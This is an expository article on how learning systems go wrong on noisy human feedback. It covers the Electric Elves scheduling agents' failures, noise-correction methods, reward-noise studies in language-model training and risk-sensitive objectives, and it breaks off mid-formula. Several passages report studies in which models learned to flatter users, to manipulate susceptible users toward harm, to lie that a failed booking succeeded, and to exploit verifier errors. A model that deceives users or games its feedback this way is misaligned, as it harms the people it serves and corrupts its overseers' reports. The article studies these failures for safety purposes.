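# Safe learning from noisy human data: protecting users from a system's temporary errors

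## How learning from people produces temporary errors

Safe learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems that keep learning while people depend on them. Such a system starts with few records of what its users want, and some of those records are wrong or one-sided. It can therefore make unreasonable decisions for weeks or months, even if its method would reach good ones given enough data. Researchers were discussing the problem under this name by the early 2000s. *Safe Learning Agents*, the proceedings of an American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium, covers subjects including control theory, driver assistance in cars and learning in primates. It also contains a paper in which the designers of an office system called Electric Elves describe its errors in some detail.

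### An office assistant that learned from its users

From 1 June 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran a team of software assistants around the clock. *Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes about 15 programs, nine of which each acted for one person. Each of these personal agents was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It tracked its user's location using the calendar, a GPS device, infrared signals inside the building and computer activity. It also moved meetings when the user was late, offered the user as a speaker at the weekly research meeting and ordered lunch. Its most common and most difficult decision was whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time.

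Friday's designers took its first learning method from CAP, an earlier program that advised its user on scheduling meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the method. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user which action he or she preferred. A standard algorithm, C4.5, used these records to build a decision tree, a chain of questions about the attributes that ends in an action. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and C4.5 built a second tree from the answers. The second tree then determined who would make each new decision. If the result was "act alone", Friday took the action that the first tree gave. Otherwise it passed the decision to the user and waited.

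Early tests looked promising, but it then turned out that Friday would wait indefinitely for a user's answer. Other attendees sat in the meeting room because the missing person's agent was still waiting for a reply. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that a user would refuse to let Friday make certain decisions and then be out of reach when one came up. The designers therefore added a time limit, so that if the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday acted alone, using the first tree.

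This fixed the waiting but undermined the second tree, which was meant to identify the decisions users wanted to make themselves. Friday now made those decisions without them if they didn't respond within five minutes.

### Four failures and their causes

Scerri and colleagues report that performance improved with the time limit, but they also describe four "dramatic failures" that the system produced once it ran day and night.

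| What the agent did | Cause the designers give | What they concluded it should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | Over-generalisation from training examples | Weighed the cost of a wrong cancellation |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced a choice, and the choice was wrong | Delayed the meeting to give the user longer to answer |
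| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | A learned rule, correctly applied, that ignored the nuisance to the other participants | Planned ahead and made one longer delay |
| Volunteered its user for a presentation he was unwilling to give | Over-generalisation from a few examples, followed by the time limit | Bought the user more time to answer |

Over-generalisation means applying a rule learned from a few examples to cases that those examples do not cover. Of the four failures, only the director's meeting and the unwanted presentation fit this description, even though over-generalisation is the fault one expects of a learning program with little data. The presentation also required a second fault. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday prompted the user first and applied the wrong rule only because no reply came in time.

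No rule was wrong in the ordinary sense in the case of the 50 delays. A five-minute postponement is sensible for someone running slightly late, and the fortieth was presumably still sensible in isolation. Together, the delays came to about four hours. Nothing in the design compared the series with a single long postponement or accounted for the burden on the people waiting.

The four cases are good evidence of how such errors arise in a working office, but they don't show how often. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe picked out striking failures and did not report how many decisions the tree version made, so readers can't calculate an error rate. They were also writing about their own system in their own research group, and three of the four failures involved Tambe's or Pynadath's agents. Between June and December 2000 the system had ten regular users and monitored nearly 700 meetings (a later retrospective,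 *Electric Elves* (2008), reports almost a dozen agents). These figures can't supply the missing count, because Scerri and colleagues also note that daily use by a number of people began only after the trees had been removed. The group later replaced the trees with a planner that weighs the downsides of its actions over a sequence of decisions, and Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, added constraints that forbid or require certain behaviour.

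### What counts as a temporary error

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. Friday's policy consisted of the two trees and the five-minute limit. The limit did as much damage as the trees, although the designers had set it by hand.

The *baseline policy* is the policy already in use, whose performance people know and accept. In this office it was mostly email. Members of the group wrote to one another to announce delays and to find a speaker for the next meeting. This took time every week, which is why they wanted agents. But a person writing such an email was unlikely to cancel the director's meeting by accident, and a new policy also has to compare well with the old one in avoiding such mistakes.

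*Noise* is the part of the recorded data that does not reflect what the person wanted or what happened. Some of it is random, such as a hurried click or a GPS reading that puts the user in the next street. Some is systematic, and the Elves' way of collecting data probably produced serious noise of this kind. Friday collected examples by asking the user, so it got a usable record only when the user answered. The first tree therefore had the fewest examples of the situations in which it had to decide alone, when the user did not answer within the time limit. Collecting more records in the same way would have left the same gap.

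*Exploration* means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them. The tree version learned from the preferences users told it, not from deliberate exploration. But each decision that the time limit forced was in effect a trial, and it affected real colleagues.

A *transient error* is a bad decision that a learning system makes for a time and that more or better data would correct. The simplest kind is over-generalisation from a handful of examples, which happens easily. For example, a user might have four records, two of cancelling a meeting and two of delaying one. If the system notes twelve yes-or-no attributes that are unrelated to her choice and are each "yes" half the time, the chance that a given attribute perfectly separates the cancellations from the delays is 2 in 16, or one in eight. The chance that at least one of the twelve does so is 1 − (7/8)¹², or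 about 80%. The system can then form a rule such as "if the meeting is on an upper floor, cancel", which fits every record but doesn't help predict her choices.

With twenty records, ten of each kind, the same chance falls to roughly 1 in 44,000. These figures don't estimate the chance for the Elves, because C4.5 has safeguards against building rules on so few cases, and real attributes are neither independent nor irrelevant. But they do show that the false rule comes from the small number of records and goes away as records accumulate.

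Scerri and colleagues saw their own failures in roughly this way. They write that, in theory, the trees might eventually have learned to balance costs and handle all the special cases, but only with a very large amount of training data. That seems right for the director's meeting and the presentation. It is half right for the weekly meeting, because more data would have improved the choice that the time limit forced but would not have removed the time limit. It is doubtful for the 50 delays, because further records of what the user preferred would most likely have confirmed the five-minute rule. Correcting that error would have required data on how much the delays annoyed everyone else, and Friday collected preferences only from its own user. In the meantime, the error would have looked like a rule that was working well.

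### Long-run and interim performance

The usual model for step-by-step decisions of this sort is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the meeting case, a state might be "five minutes to go, user in her office, no answer yet". The actions are to ask, wait, delay and cancel. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state (she answers, she sets off for the room, she stays silent), and they depend only on the present state and the action taken. The rewards assign numbers to the results, with a gain for a meeting that starts on time with everyone there and a loss for each minute that people sit waiting. A policy is a function from states to actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

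A system that is still learning does not have the true transition probabilities and rewards, so it will sometimes take an action other than the best. *Regret* measures what this costs. It is the total reward lost, over a period, against always taking the best action. If L₁ is the loss at the first decision, L₂ the loss at the second, and so on, the regret after T decisions is

R(T) = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T.

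A typical theoretical guarantee is that R(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero. This is useful, but it describes only the limit, which no finite run of early errors can affect. An agent that got its first 200 decisions wrong and every later one right would still meet the guarantee.

Guarantees with explicit numbers are more informative, though often not by much in the early period. Suppose each loss lies between 0 and 1, and someone has proved that R(T) is at most 10√T. (The 10 is invented; in real results the factor depends on such things as the number of states and actions.) An agent can lose at most 1 per decision, so its regret cannot exceed T even without the guarantee. Since 10√T is at least T during the first 100 decisions, the guarantee excludes nothing in that period.

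Over seven months, some users of the Elves had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. Counting one decision per meeting, the guarantee would have ruled out nothing for the first group in that time, not even a wrong decision at every meeting. Someone with 250 evenly spaced meetings would have passed the hundredth towards the end of the third month. Even after all 250, the bound would still permit an average loss of 0.63 per meeting. The method might do far better than its bound, as many methods do, but someone deciding at the outset whether to turn the system on cannot learn that from the theorem.

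Regret also hides how losses are distributed, because it measures only their total, and this problem does not go away with time. For example, suppose two hypothetical agents manage the same 250 meetings. The first interrupts its user needlessly before every meeting and loses half a point each time, for a total of 125 points. The second makes a single mistake, cancelling a meeting with the division director, and loses 100 points. The second agent has lower regret, but many users would prefer the first.

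A large enough penalty for the cancellation would reverse the order, but somebody would have to think of the director's meeting in advance and set that penalty. The tree version of the Friday example had no penalties at all. Many guarantees also concern *expected* regret, which counts a 1% chance of losing 100 points the same as a certain loss of one point. Two systems can therefore have the same expected regret even if one slightly irritates every user and the other seriously harms one user in a hundred.

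### Why people are hard to learn from

A program that learns a board game can play against itself millions of times, but Friday could not call extra meetings to learn from. If each of a dozen attributes had only two possible values, there would be 4,096 combinations, and even the busiest Elves user, with around 250 meetings, could have supplied examples of about 6% of them. The learner has to generalise to the rest. Mistakes also tend to matter most in rare cases. For example, most people meet their division director much less often than they meet their own research group, so there are fewer records of meetings with the director.

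Pooling the records of all ten users would give a larger sample. This is clearly right for some quantities, such as how long it takes to walk to the meeting room, but it works less well for preferences. Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members* that people differ in their preferences and in how much autonomy they are willing to grant. A rule averaged over the group may suit nobody, and a new user who starts with it inherits errors that only their own data can remove.

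Silence is a second source of trouble. A user who does not reply may be driving, may not have seen the message, may be thinking it over, or may consider the answer obvious. Scerri and colleagues mention that an agent that has handed over a decision by email may not be able to tell whether the user has read it. The five-minute limit treated all these cases as permission to proceed. In a later model of such handovers, Scerri and colleagues assume that a user in her office takes five minutes to respond on average, with a constant chance of responding at each moment until she does. On that assumption, the limit would run out on a user who was at her desk and willing to answer with probability e⁻¹, or about 37% of the time. The figure depends on the model and nobody measured it, but it suggests that the limit, which the designers had introduced as a last resort, would often have run out.

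Preferences also change. Message traffic among the Elves dropped during vacations and final exams, and a rule about when a researcher is glad to postpone a meeting may hold during term and fail a month later. The old records then become noise because they reflect what the person used to want. A long history can make this worse, because new examples have to outweigh the old ones before the rule changes. The promise that errors will die out usually depends on there being one fixed best policy to approach. If the user's wishes shift every few months, the system keeps returning to something like its first weeks, and the temporary errors recur for as long as it is in use. The agents can cause part of the shift themselves: some of the Elves' users began arriving a minute or two early because they feared Friday would decide they were late and delay the meeting.

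Finally, the person who teaches the system is often not the one who suffers from its mistakes. When Friday delayed a meeting, it wasted the time of the other people invited, who had given it no examples and could not correct it. The retrospective *Electric Elves* lists social norms in the office among the issues the project had not anticipated. Performance measures can leave out this harm entirely. If the reward counts only the convenience of the agent's own user, and that user was glad of five more minutes each time, then every one of the almost 50 delays was the best available action, and the regret for the whole afternoon was zero.

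## Measuring noise in the data and its effect on decisions

Friday's designers worked out afterwards what had misled it. Anyone running such a system would rather know while the records are still coming in. They would also want to know what kind of noise the records contain, because each kind needs different treatment. Random errors average out as records accumulate, but a systematic error stays, and more records make the system more confident in it.

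### Kinds of noise and their signs

| Kind of noise | Sign | Effect of collecting more records the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The same person answers the same question differently on another day, with no pattern in the differences | The errors average out |
| Faulty sensing | Errors follow a device, a place or a time of day, and a second instrument disagrees | Helps only if the fault is random |
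| Systematic bias in feedback | Repeated answers agree with each other but not with an independent check | The error stays and looks more certain |
| Missing replies | The reply rate changes with the situation or with what the system did | The same gap remains |
| Data shaped by the system's own past actions | Some actions have almost no records, and the records change when the policy changes | The gaps fill slowly or never |
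| Deliberate manipulation | A few accounts cause most of a change, often at the same time and to their own advantage | The manipulator gets more chances |

Random slips are the easiest kind of noise to measure. The designer asks people the same yes-or-no question twice, some time apart. If each answer is wrong with probability r, independently of the other, the two answers differ with probability 2r(1 − r). Users who contradict themselves 32% of the time therefore have a slip rate of about 20%. This test doesn't detect bias, because a biased answer comes out the same both times. To find bias, the designer needs an outside check, such as comparing users' claims about being on time with their actual arrival times.

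*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training language models with automatic graders, defines the difference between random and systematic grading errors. An error is random if, given whether the answer was right, its probability doesn't depend on anything else about the question or answer. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The model being trained can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, so a rare systematic error can do more harm than a common random one.

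A single thumbs-up button can produce several kinds of noise at once, as *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes for a public chat system. Users often rated the final answer but not the clarifying questions before it, so a model trained to predict ratings came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, which taught the model to favour flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The share of positive ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the quality of the answer. The developers eventually stopped training the chat system directly to raise the predicted ratings, and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

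Systems can work around missing replies by inferring feedback from what users write next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried this on two large collections of real chats in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

Accurate feedback can also become noise if the system misjudges what it applies to. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correction may concern one action, a wrong guess about the user's goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help. A user who says "don't move that meeting" may mean only that meeting. The paper also describes an everyday form of manipulation, where people misstate their constraints to get a better time slot from someone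 else's scheduling assistant.

### What a few observations are worth

Even purely random noise causes trouble when each user has few records. Suppose a system has to learn which of two options each user prefers, and each observation points to the right one with probability 0.7. The system goes with the majority. After five observations it is wrong if three or more of them mislead it, which has probability

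10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.163.

The chance that a user has the wrong rule is about 16% after five observations, 5% after 15 and 1.75% after 25. Among 200 users with five observations each, about 33 have the wrong rule. The overall success rate of 84% does not show that these same 33 people get the wrong treatment every time until their own records correct it. The least busy Elves users had fewer than 20 meetings in seven months, so at one observation per meeting they would have needed more than five months to collect 15.

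The number of observations the system needs depends strongly on how reliable each one is. At a reliability of 0.6, the majority of 25 observations is wrong about 15% of the time, roughly as often as the majority of five at 0.7. As a rule of thumb, halving the distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of observations needed.

A system can also wait for a clearer majority. If it adopts a rule only when at least four of the five observations agree, about 6 of the 200 users get the wrong rule and 106 get the right one. The other 88 have no rule yet, so the system needs another way to handle them.

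### Wrong labels and rare cases

A related calculation applies when the system estimates how common something is. Let p be the true proportion of cases in which users want a meeting delayed, and let each recorded answer be wrong with probability r, whichever way it should have gone. The system then records "delay" in a proportion p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r of cases, which simplifies to

observed rate = r + (1 − 2r)p.

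With r = 0.2, a true rate of 90% looks like 74%, and a true rate of 10% looks like 26%. All differences between rates shrink to 60% of their real size. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of records, the system needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many records to estimate p as precisely as it could from clean ones. The factor is 6.25 at r = 0.3 and 25 at r = 0.4.

These factors hold when p is near one half. They are larger for rare cases, because most of the recorded instances are mistakes. If users really want a cancellation in 2% of cases and r is 0.2, the system records one in 21.2% of cases, and fewer than one in twelve of those records is genuine. The system would need about 24 times as much data as with clean records. This matters because the decisions where mistakes do the most harm are often rare, as with the director's meeting.

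The formula can be rearranged to find p from the observed rate: p = (observed rate − r)/(1 − 2r). The result is accurate only if the value of r is. If the observed rate is 74% and the true error rate is 20%, p is 90%. Someone who assumes a 10% error rate gets 80% instead. Someone who assumes 30% gets 110%, which at least shows that the assumption is wrong.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Noise causes further harm when a system compares several actions. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the system has an unbiased estimate of each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average, so a system that picks the action with the highest estimate will overestimate that action's value by about 1.54 on average. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and reduce the overestimate to 0.77.

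The effect favours the actions the system knows least about. Suppose the system knows that one well-tested action is worth exactly 0. Nine new actions are also worth 0, but their estimates have a standard error of 1. The system chooses the well-tested action only if all nine estimates fall below 0, which happens once in 512 times. Even if the well-tested action is better than the others by one unit, the system chooses it only 21% of the time. Anyone comparing a baseline policy with a batch of new candidates faces this problem.

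In step-by-step decisions, the error also spreads. Many learning methods value a state by the highest estimate among its available actions, so an overestimate at a late step raises the estimates for the earlier steps leading to it.

A *double estimator* splits the records in half, then uses one half to choose an action and the other to estimate that action's value. Errors in the second half don't affect the choice, so in the ten-action example the expected estimate is 0, the correct value. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt applied the idea to Q-learning, a standard learning method, and called the result double Q-learning. The double estimator improves the system's value estimates more than its choices, which in this simple version use only half the data. When the actions differ in value, the estimate also tends to fall below the value of the best action, because the system sometimes picks a worse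 one. For a system that acts on people, underestimating an action's value is usually safer than overestimating it. Splitting the records doesn't correct systematic errors, because they appear in both halves.

### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is to collect several labels for each case and take the majority. If each label is independently wrong with probability 0.2, three labels reduce the error to 10.4% and five to 5.8%. Repeating questions isn't always the best use of people's time, though. For estimating how common a preference is, 300 answers about 300 different meetings give about as much information as 108 perfect ones, whereas three answers about each of 100 meetings can't give more than 100 perfect ones would. Repeats are more useful when a decision depends on a single case or when the designer needs to measure the error rate r. They help less when errors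 aren't independent, because three people who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong answer.

Other methods keep one label per case and adjust the arithmetic. A learning program normally fits its rule by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the rule matches each label. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan and colleagues replace this with a corrected loss, which for symmetric noise is

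[(1 − r) × loss for the recorded label − r × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2r).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss for the true label. With a flip rate of r = 0.2, the program multiplies the loss for each record's given label by 1.33 and the loss for the opposite label by −0.33, then adds the two. This removes the bias, but the program still needs extra data because the larger weights give individual records more influence.

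Wang, Liu and Li applied the same idea to rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020). Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, a bad action gets a 1 with probability ρ₀, and a good action gets a 0 with probability ρ₁. The corrected reward is (observed reward − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. The corrected rewards average exactly 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a test with these two rates, in which language models learned to solve maths problems. On average over six sets of test problems, two forms of correction brought the models close to the results of training without noise.

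These methods assume that the error rates are known and depend only on the true label. Wang, Liu and Li estimate these rates by observing the same situation repeatedly and treating the majority as the truth. This works poorly if situations seldom recur, and it fails if the error is systematic, because the majority is then wrong too. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that flip rates between labels make sense for a fixed list of classes but not for open-ended answers, which can be wrong in any number of ways.

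Robust averages, such as the median, can be used without knowing the error rates. If nine recorded walks to the meeting room took 5 minutes and a GPS fault made a tenth look like 95, the mean is 14 minutes but the median is still 5. Using the median this way assumes that extreme records are faults, which is often reasonable for sensor data but not for records of harm. A cancelled meeting with the director would be a real loss and also an extreme record, so the median loss would not reflect it.

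Some corrections are noisy because people can't easily express just the thing they mean. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied a robot arm that learns from being pushed. For example, the arm might carry a coffee mug too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. The researchers assume that this person wants the robot to maximise

θ·φ − λ‖u‖²,

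where φ is a list of features of the movement, such as the mug's height and angle, θ gives the weight of each feature, u is the person's push and λ sets the cost of having to push at all. The robot doesn't know θ, so it treats each push as evidence about it. But an arm with seven joints is hard to push cleanly, and lowering the mug may also tilt it. A robot that updates every weight then learns that the person wants the mug tilted.

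Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They propose updating only the feature most closely related to the push, and they compared this with updating every feature in a user study. Overall, their results favour robots that learn from pushes, both in task performance and in user satisfaction. Updating one feature at a time assumes that people correct one thing at a time, so a user who wants the mug both lower and more upright may have to push twice. The robot's list of features must also include the one the user wants to correct. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent has to recognise when it cannot represent what someone is trying to teach it.

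### Errors that a system learns to exploit

None of these corrections helps much if the system can influence the feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some of these users easily influenced, so that they gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, while the rest gave good ratings for sound advice.

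Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to identify them and encourage them in harmful behaviour, while giving other users appropriate advice. Random noise would hardly matter here, since by the calculation above a 2% flip rate raises the data needed by about 9%. But the misleading ratings came from users whom the model could recognise from their background descriptions, so it could get higher ratings by treating them differently.

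In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to get bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chat model began talking users out of booking. Adding standard safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

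The users were simulated, and their descriptions usually hinted that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues report that the result holds without such hints. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in practice. They also show that monitoring by averages can miss such harm. In the 2% case, standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear found no difference from the original model. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those in training, which contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

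### How much noise language-model training tolerates

When language models train on problems with checkable answers, researchers can add a known amount of noise and measure its effect exactly. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program called a verifier marks them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Recent experimental results seem to conflict on how well the method works when the marks are wrong.

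Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. They inverted all the marks in a group with probability p, so that failed tests counted as passes and passed tests as failures. Training on clean marks raised the model's score from 0.487 to 0.890. The average drop in score from adding noise stayed within one percentage point for p up to 0.20 and was about two points at 0.30. From 0.40 upwards, the score fell substantially. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty; at 0.20, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A smaller experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had similar results. A model with a billion parameters, trained on school maths with 10% of the marks flipped, kept 91% of the gain from clean training in one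 run and 106% in another.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in a dataset used to support that claim were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose answers were all wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10% lower than a model trained on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for presenting the answer in the right format. Smaller shares of wrong answers also lowered the score, by 1.5% when one answer in ten was wrong.

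At low noise the results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. With p at 0.10, Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of 0.6 points, though the two papers used different tasks. At higher levels the kind of noise matters more. Plesner and colleagues redrew the flips each time a problem came up, so at p = 0.20 a problem that the model met ten times would be graded correctly about eight times. Zhu and Kang used a fixed answer key, which repeated the same errors every time. They also took the key's wrong answers from the model they were training, which already tended to give them. That model collected 149% more reward than on clean data, and its answers became less varied. An assistant that learns from records of its own past decisions could have the same problem.

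Theory suggests that training can tolerate random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training in terms of J, the rate at which the verifier accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If J is positive, noisy training reaches the same result as clean training but takes longer, about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. When good and bad answers are mismarked at the same rate r, J is 1 − 2r, the factor from the label-noise formula, so learning would reverse only if more than half the marks were wrong. The analysis assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is good. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites evidence that rule-based verifiers wrongly reject more answers as the model improves, so J may also change during training.

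*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares how random and systematic verifier errors affect the training of two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Random errors delayed training but left final performance about the same, as did a verifier that rejected correct answers for being in English. When the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing a certain trigger, performance levelled off early or collapsed, depending on the trigger. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar problem in a single run that replaced the Python tests with a small language model as judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the real scores fell. The policy can exploit wrong acceptances, so an overall error rate isn't enough to judge a verifier by.

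How much noise a model tolerates also depends on its earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. Most models tolerated 30% wrong answers. Qwen models, which had already been trained on a lot of maths, kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong answers, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. On maths, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them.

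This is harder to reconcile with Zhu and Kang, who also used fixed wrong answers and a Qwen model. The difference may be partly in how they judge results. Rahman and colleagues emphasise whether a model still improves on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it falls short of clean training. A model that gains 20 points where clean data would have given it 24 does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Some of the "wrong" answers in Rahman and colleagues' data might also have been right, as some were in the dataset that Zhu and Kang checked.

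Zhu and Kang's other experiment is more relevant to a system that learns from people, because it used real human mistakes. They checked 600 examples by hand from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A reward correction designed for noisy data didn't reliably reduce the gap. A small team can check 600 records, so a check like this is probably worth doing before relying on any of the mathematical corrections.

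## Deciding what counts as harm and how much risk to accept

Even perfect records of what people chose and what followed would not settle which results count as harm, or how likely a harm may be before the system has to avoid it. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) ask designers of software agents how to define harm formally, how an agent can avoid harm without an impractical amount of computation, what it should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goals, and when it should prevent people from harming themselves.

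### Harms that no order can justify

Weld and Etzioni describe a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they propose two kinds of standing instruction. A "dont-disturb" instruction names a condition that the agent must never make false, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape". A "restore" instruction names a condition that the agent may break while it works but should make true again afterwards. For example, it may uncompress old mail to search it, but should then compress it again.

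The two differ in whether they outrank orders. The agent must refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete valuable files, but it goes ahead with a job that can only be done by leaving one file uncompressed.

Both instructions define harm relative to the state in which the agent found things. If a private file was already open to everyone, the agent does not have to close it. This keeps the instructions consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But it also means inaction never counts as harm, which doesn't suit an assistant like Friday, whose first serious fault was to wait indefinitely. Weld and Etzioni discuss agents that also step in to prevent harm by others, and expect users to find such agents extremely annoying.

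Their scheme assumes that the agent knows the state of the world and the exact effect of every action. They leave open how to relax this assumption and how to handle trade-offs without heavy computation. A system that learns from noisy data can't avoid either problem. Its designers can't guarantee that it will never cancel the wrong meeting, so they have to say how small the chance must be and what they would give up to reduce it.

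### Changing the objective or the exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. One group changes the objective so that the system no longer maximises only average reward. The other keeps the objective but changes how the system explores, for example by starting from a teacher's demonstrations or letting the system ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The groups overlap because a system with a different objective will also try different actions.

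García and Fernández point out that most methods that change the objective aim to produce a safe policy by the end of learning, not to make the learning itself safe. A system can therefore be "risk-averse" in the technical sense and still do a lot of damage to users in its first month.

Safe exploration also needs a definition of what is unsafe, so choosing the objective comes first. In the table, R is the total reward over some period, E[R] is its average, and C is the total cost, counted separately from reward.

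| Criterion | Choose the policy that | A use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | maximises E[R] | Ordering lunch, where mistakes are small and average out |
| Worst case | maximises the lowest R that can occur | A single decision with a short, known list of outcomes, one of them ruinous |
| Cap on the probability of a bad state | maximises E[R] subject to P(bad state) ≤ ω | Cancelling a meeting with the division director |
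| Cap on expected cumulative cost | maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d | Limiting the minutes that colleagues spend waiting |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | maximises the average of R over the worst fraction α of cases | Losses that vary in size and fall heavily on a few users |
| No worse than the baseline | maximises E[R] subject to E[R] ≥ E₀[R] − m, where E₀[R] is the baseline policy's average and m an agreed margin | Replacing a policy that people already accept |

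Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion and proposed judging policies by their worst case instead. García and Fernández reproduce an example of his in which one policy earns 311 + 2γ on average and another earns 310 + 2γ, where γ discounts later rewards. The first policy can earn as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second never earns less than its average. Choosing the first for its higher expected value therefore gains one point on average but risks earning 266 points less than the second would.

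Heger's learning method keeps the lowest value it has calculated so far for each action. This makes the method vulnerable to noise, because the estimate can only go down and one false record of a disaster lowers it permanently.

The worst case is also useless for comparing policies that share the same worst outcome. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give an example with a simulated agent on a grid of 36 squares. Eleven squares along two edges are error states, and the agent moves in the wrong direction 21% of the time. Any policy might end in an error state, so all have the same worst case. The researchers instead define the risk of a policy π from a starting state x as

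ρ(x) = P(the system ever enters an error state, starting from x and following π)

and require it to stay below a cap ω, here 0.13. The policy with the highest value scored 0.46 but broke the cap from two of the 25 safe squares. The policy with the lowest risk met the cap from all 25 and scored 0.442, so on this grid the extra safety cost about 4% of the value.

Geibel and Wysotzki object to simply subtracting a large penalty whenever something terrible happens, because the designer then doesn't know how likely that is. They also think it inappropriate to count an explosion at a chemical plant in the same number as the plant's yield, especially if it could kill people. Capping the risk at ω keeps the explosion risk separate from the yield, although choosing ω still means judging how much yield a smaller risk is worth.

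A cap on expected cost works similarly for harms that build up, and some algorithms keep a system under such a cap as it learns. But a cap on the average still allows rare, large costs. For example, an average limit of two minutes' waiting per meeting permits a 100-minute wait at one meeting in fifty if there is no wait at the others. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore caps the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total cost, which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes.

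When applied to rewards, CVaR has the formula

CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × E[max(b − R, 0)] }.

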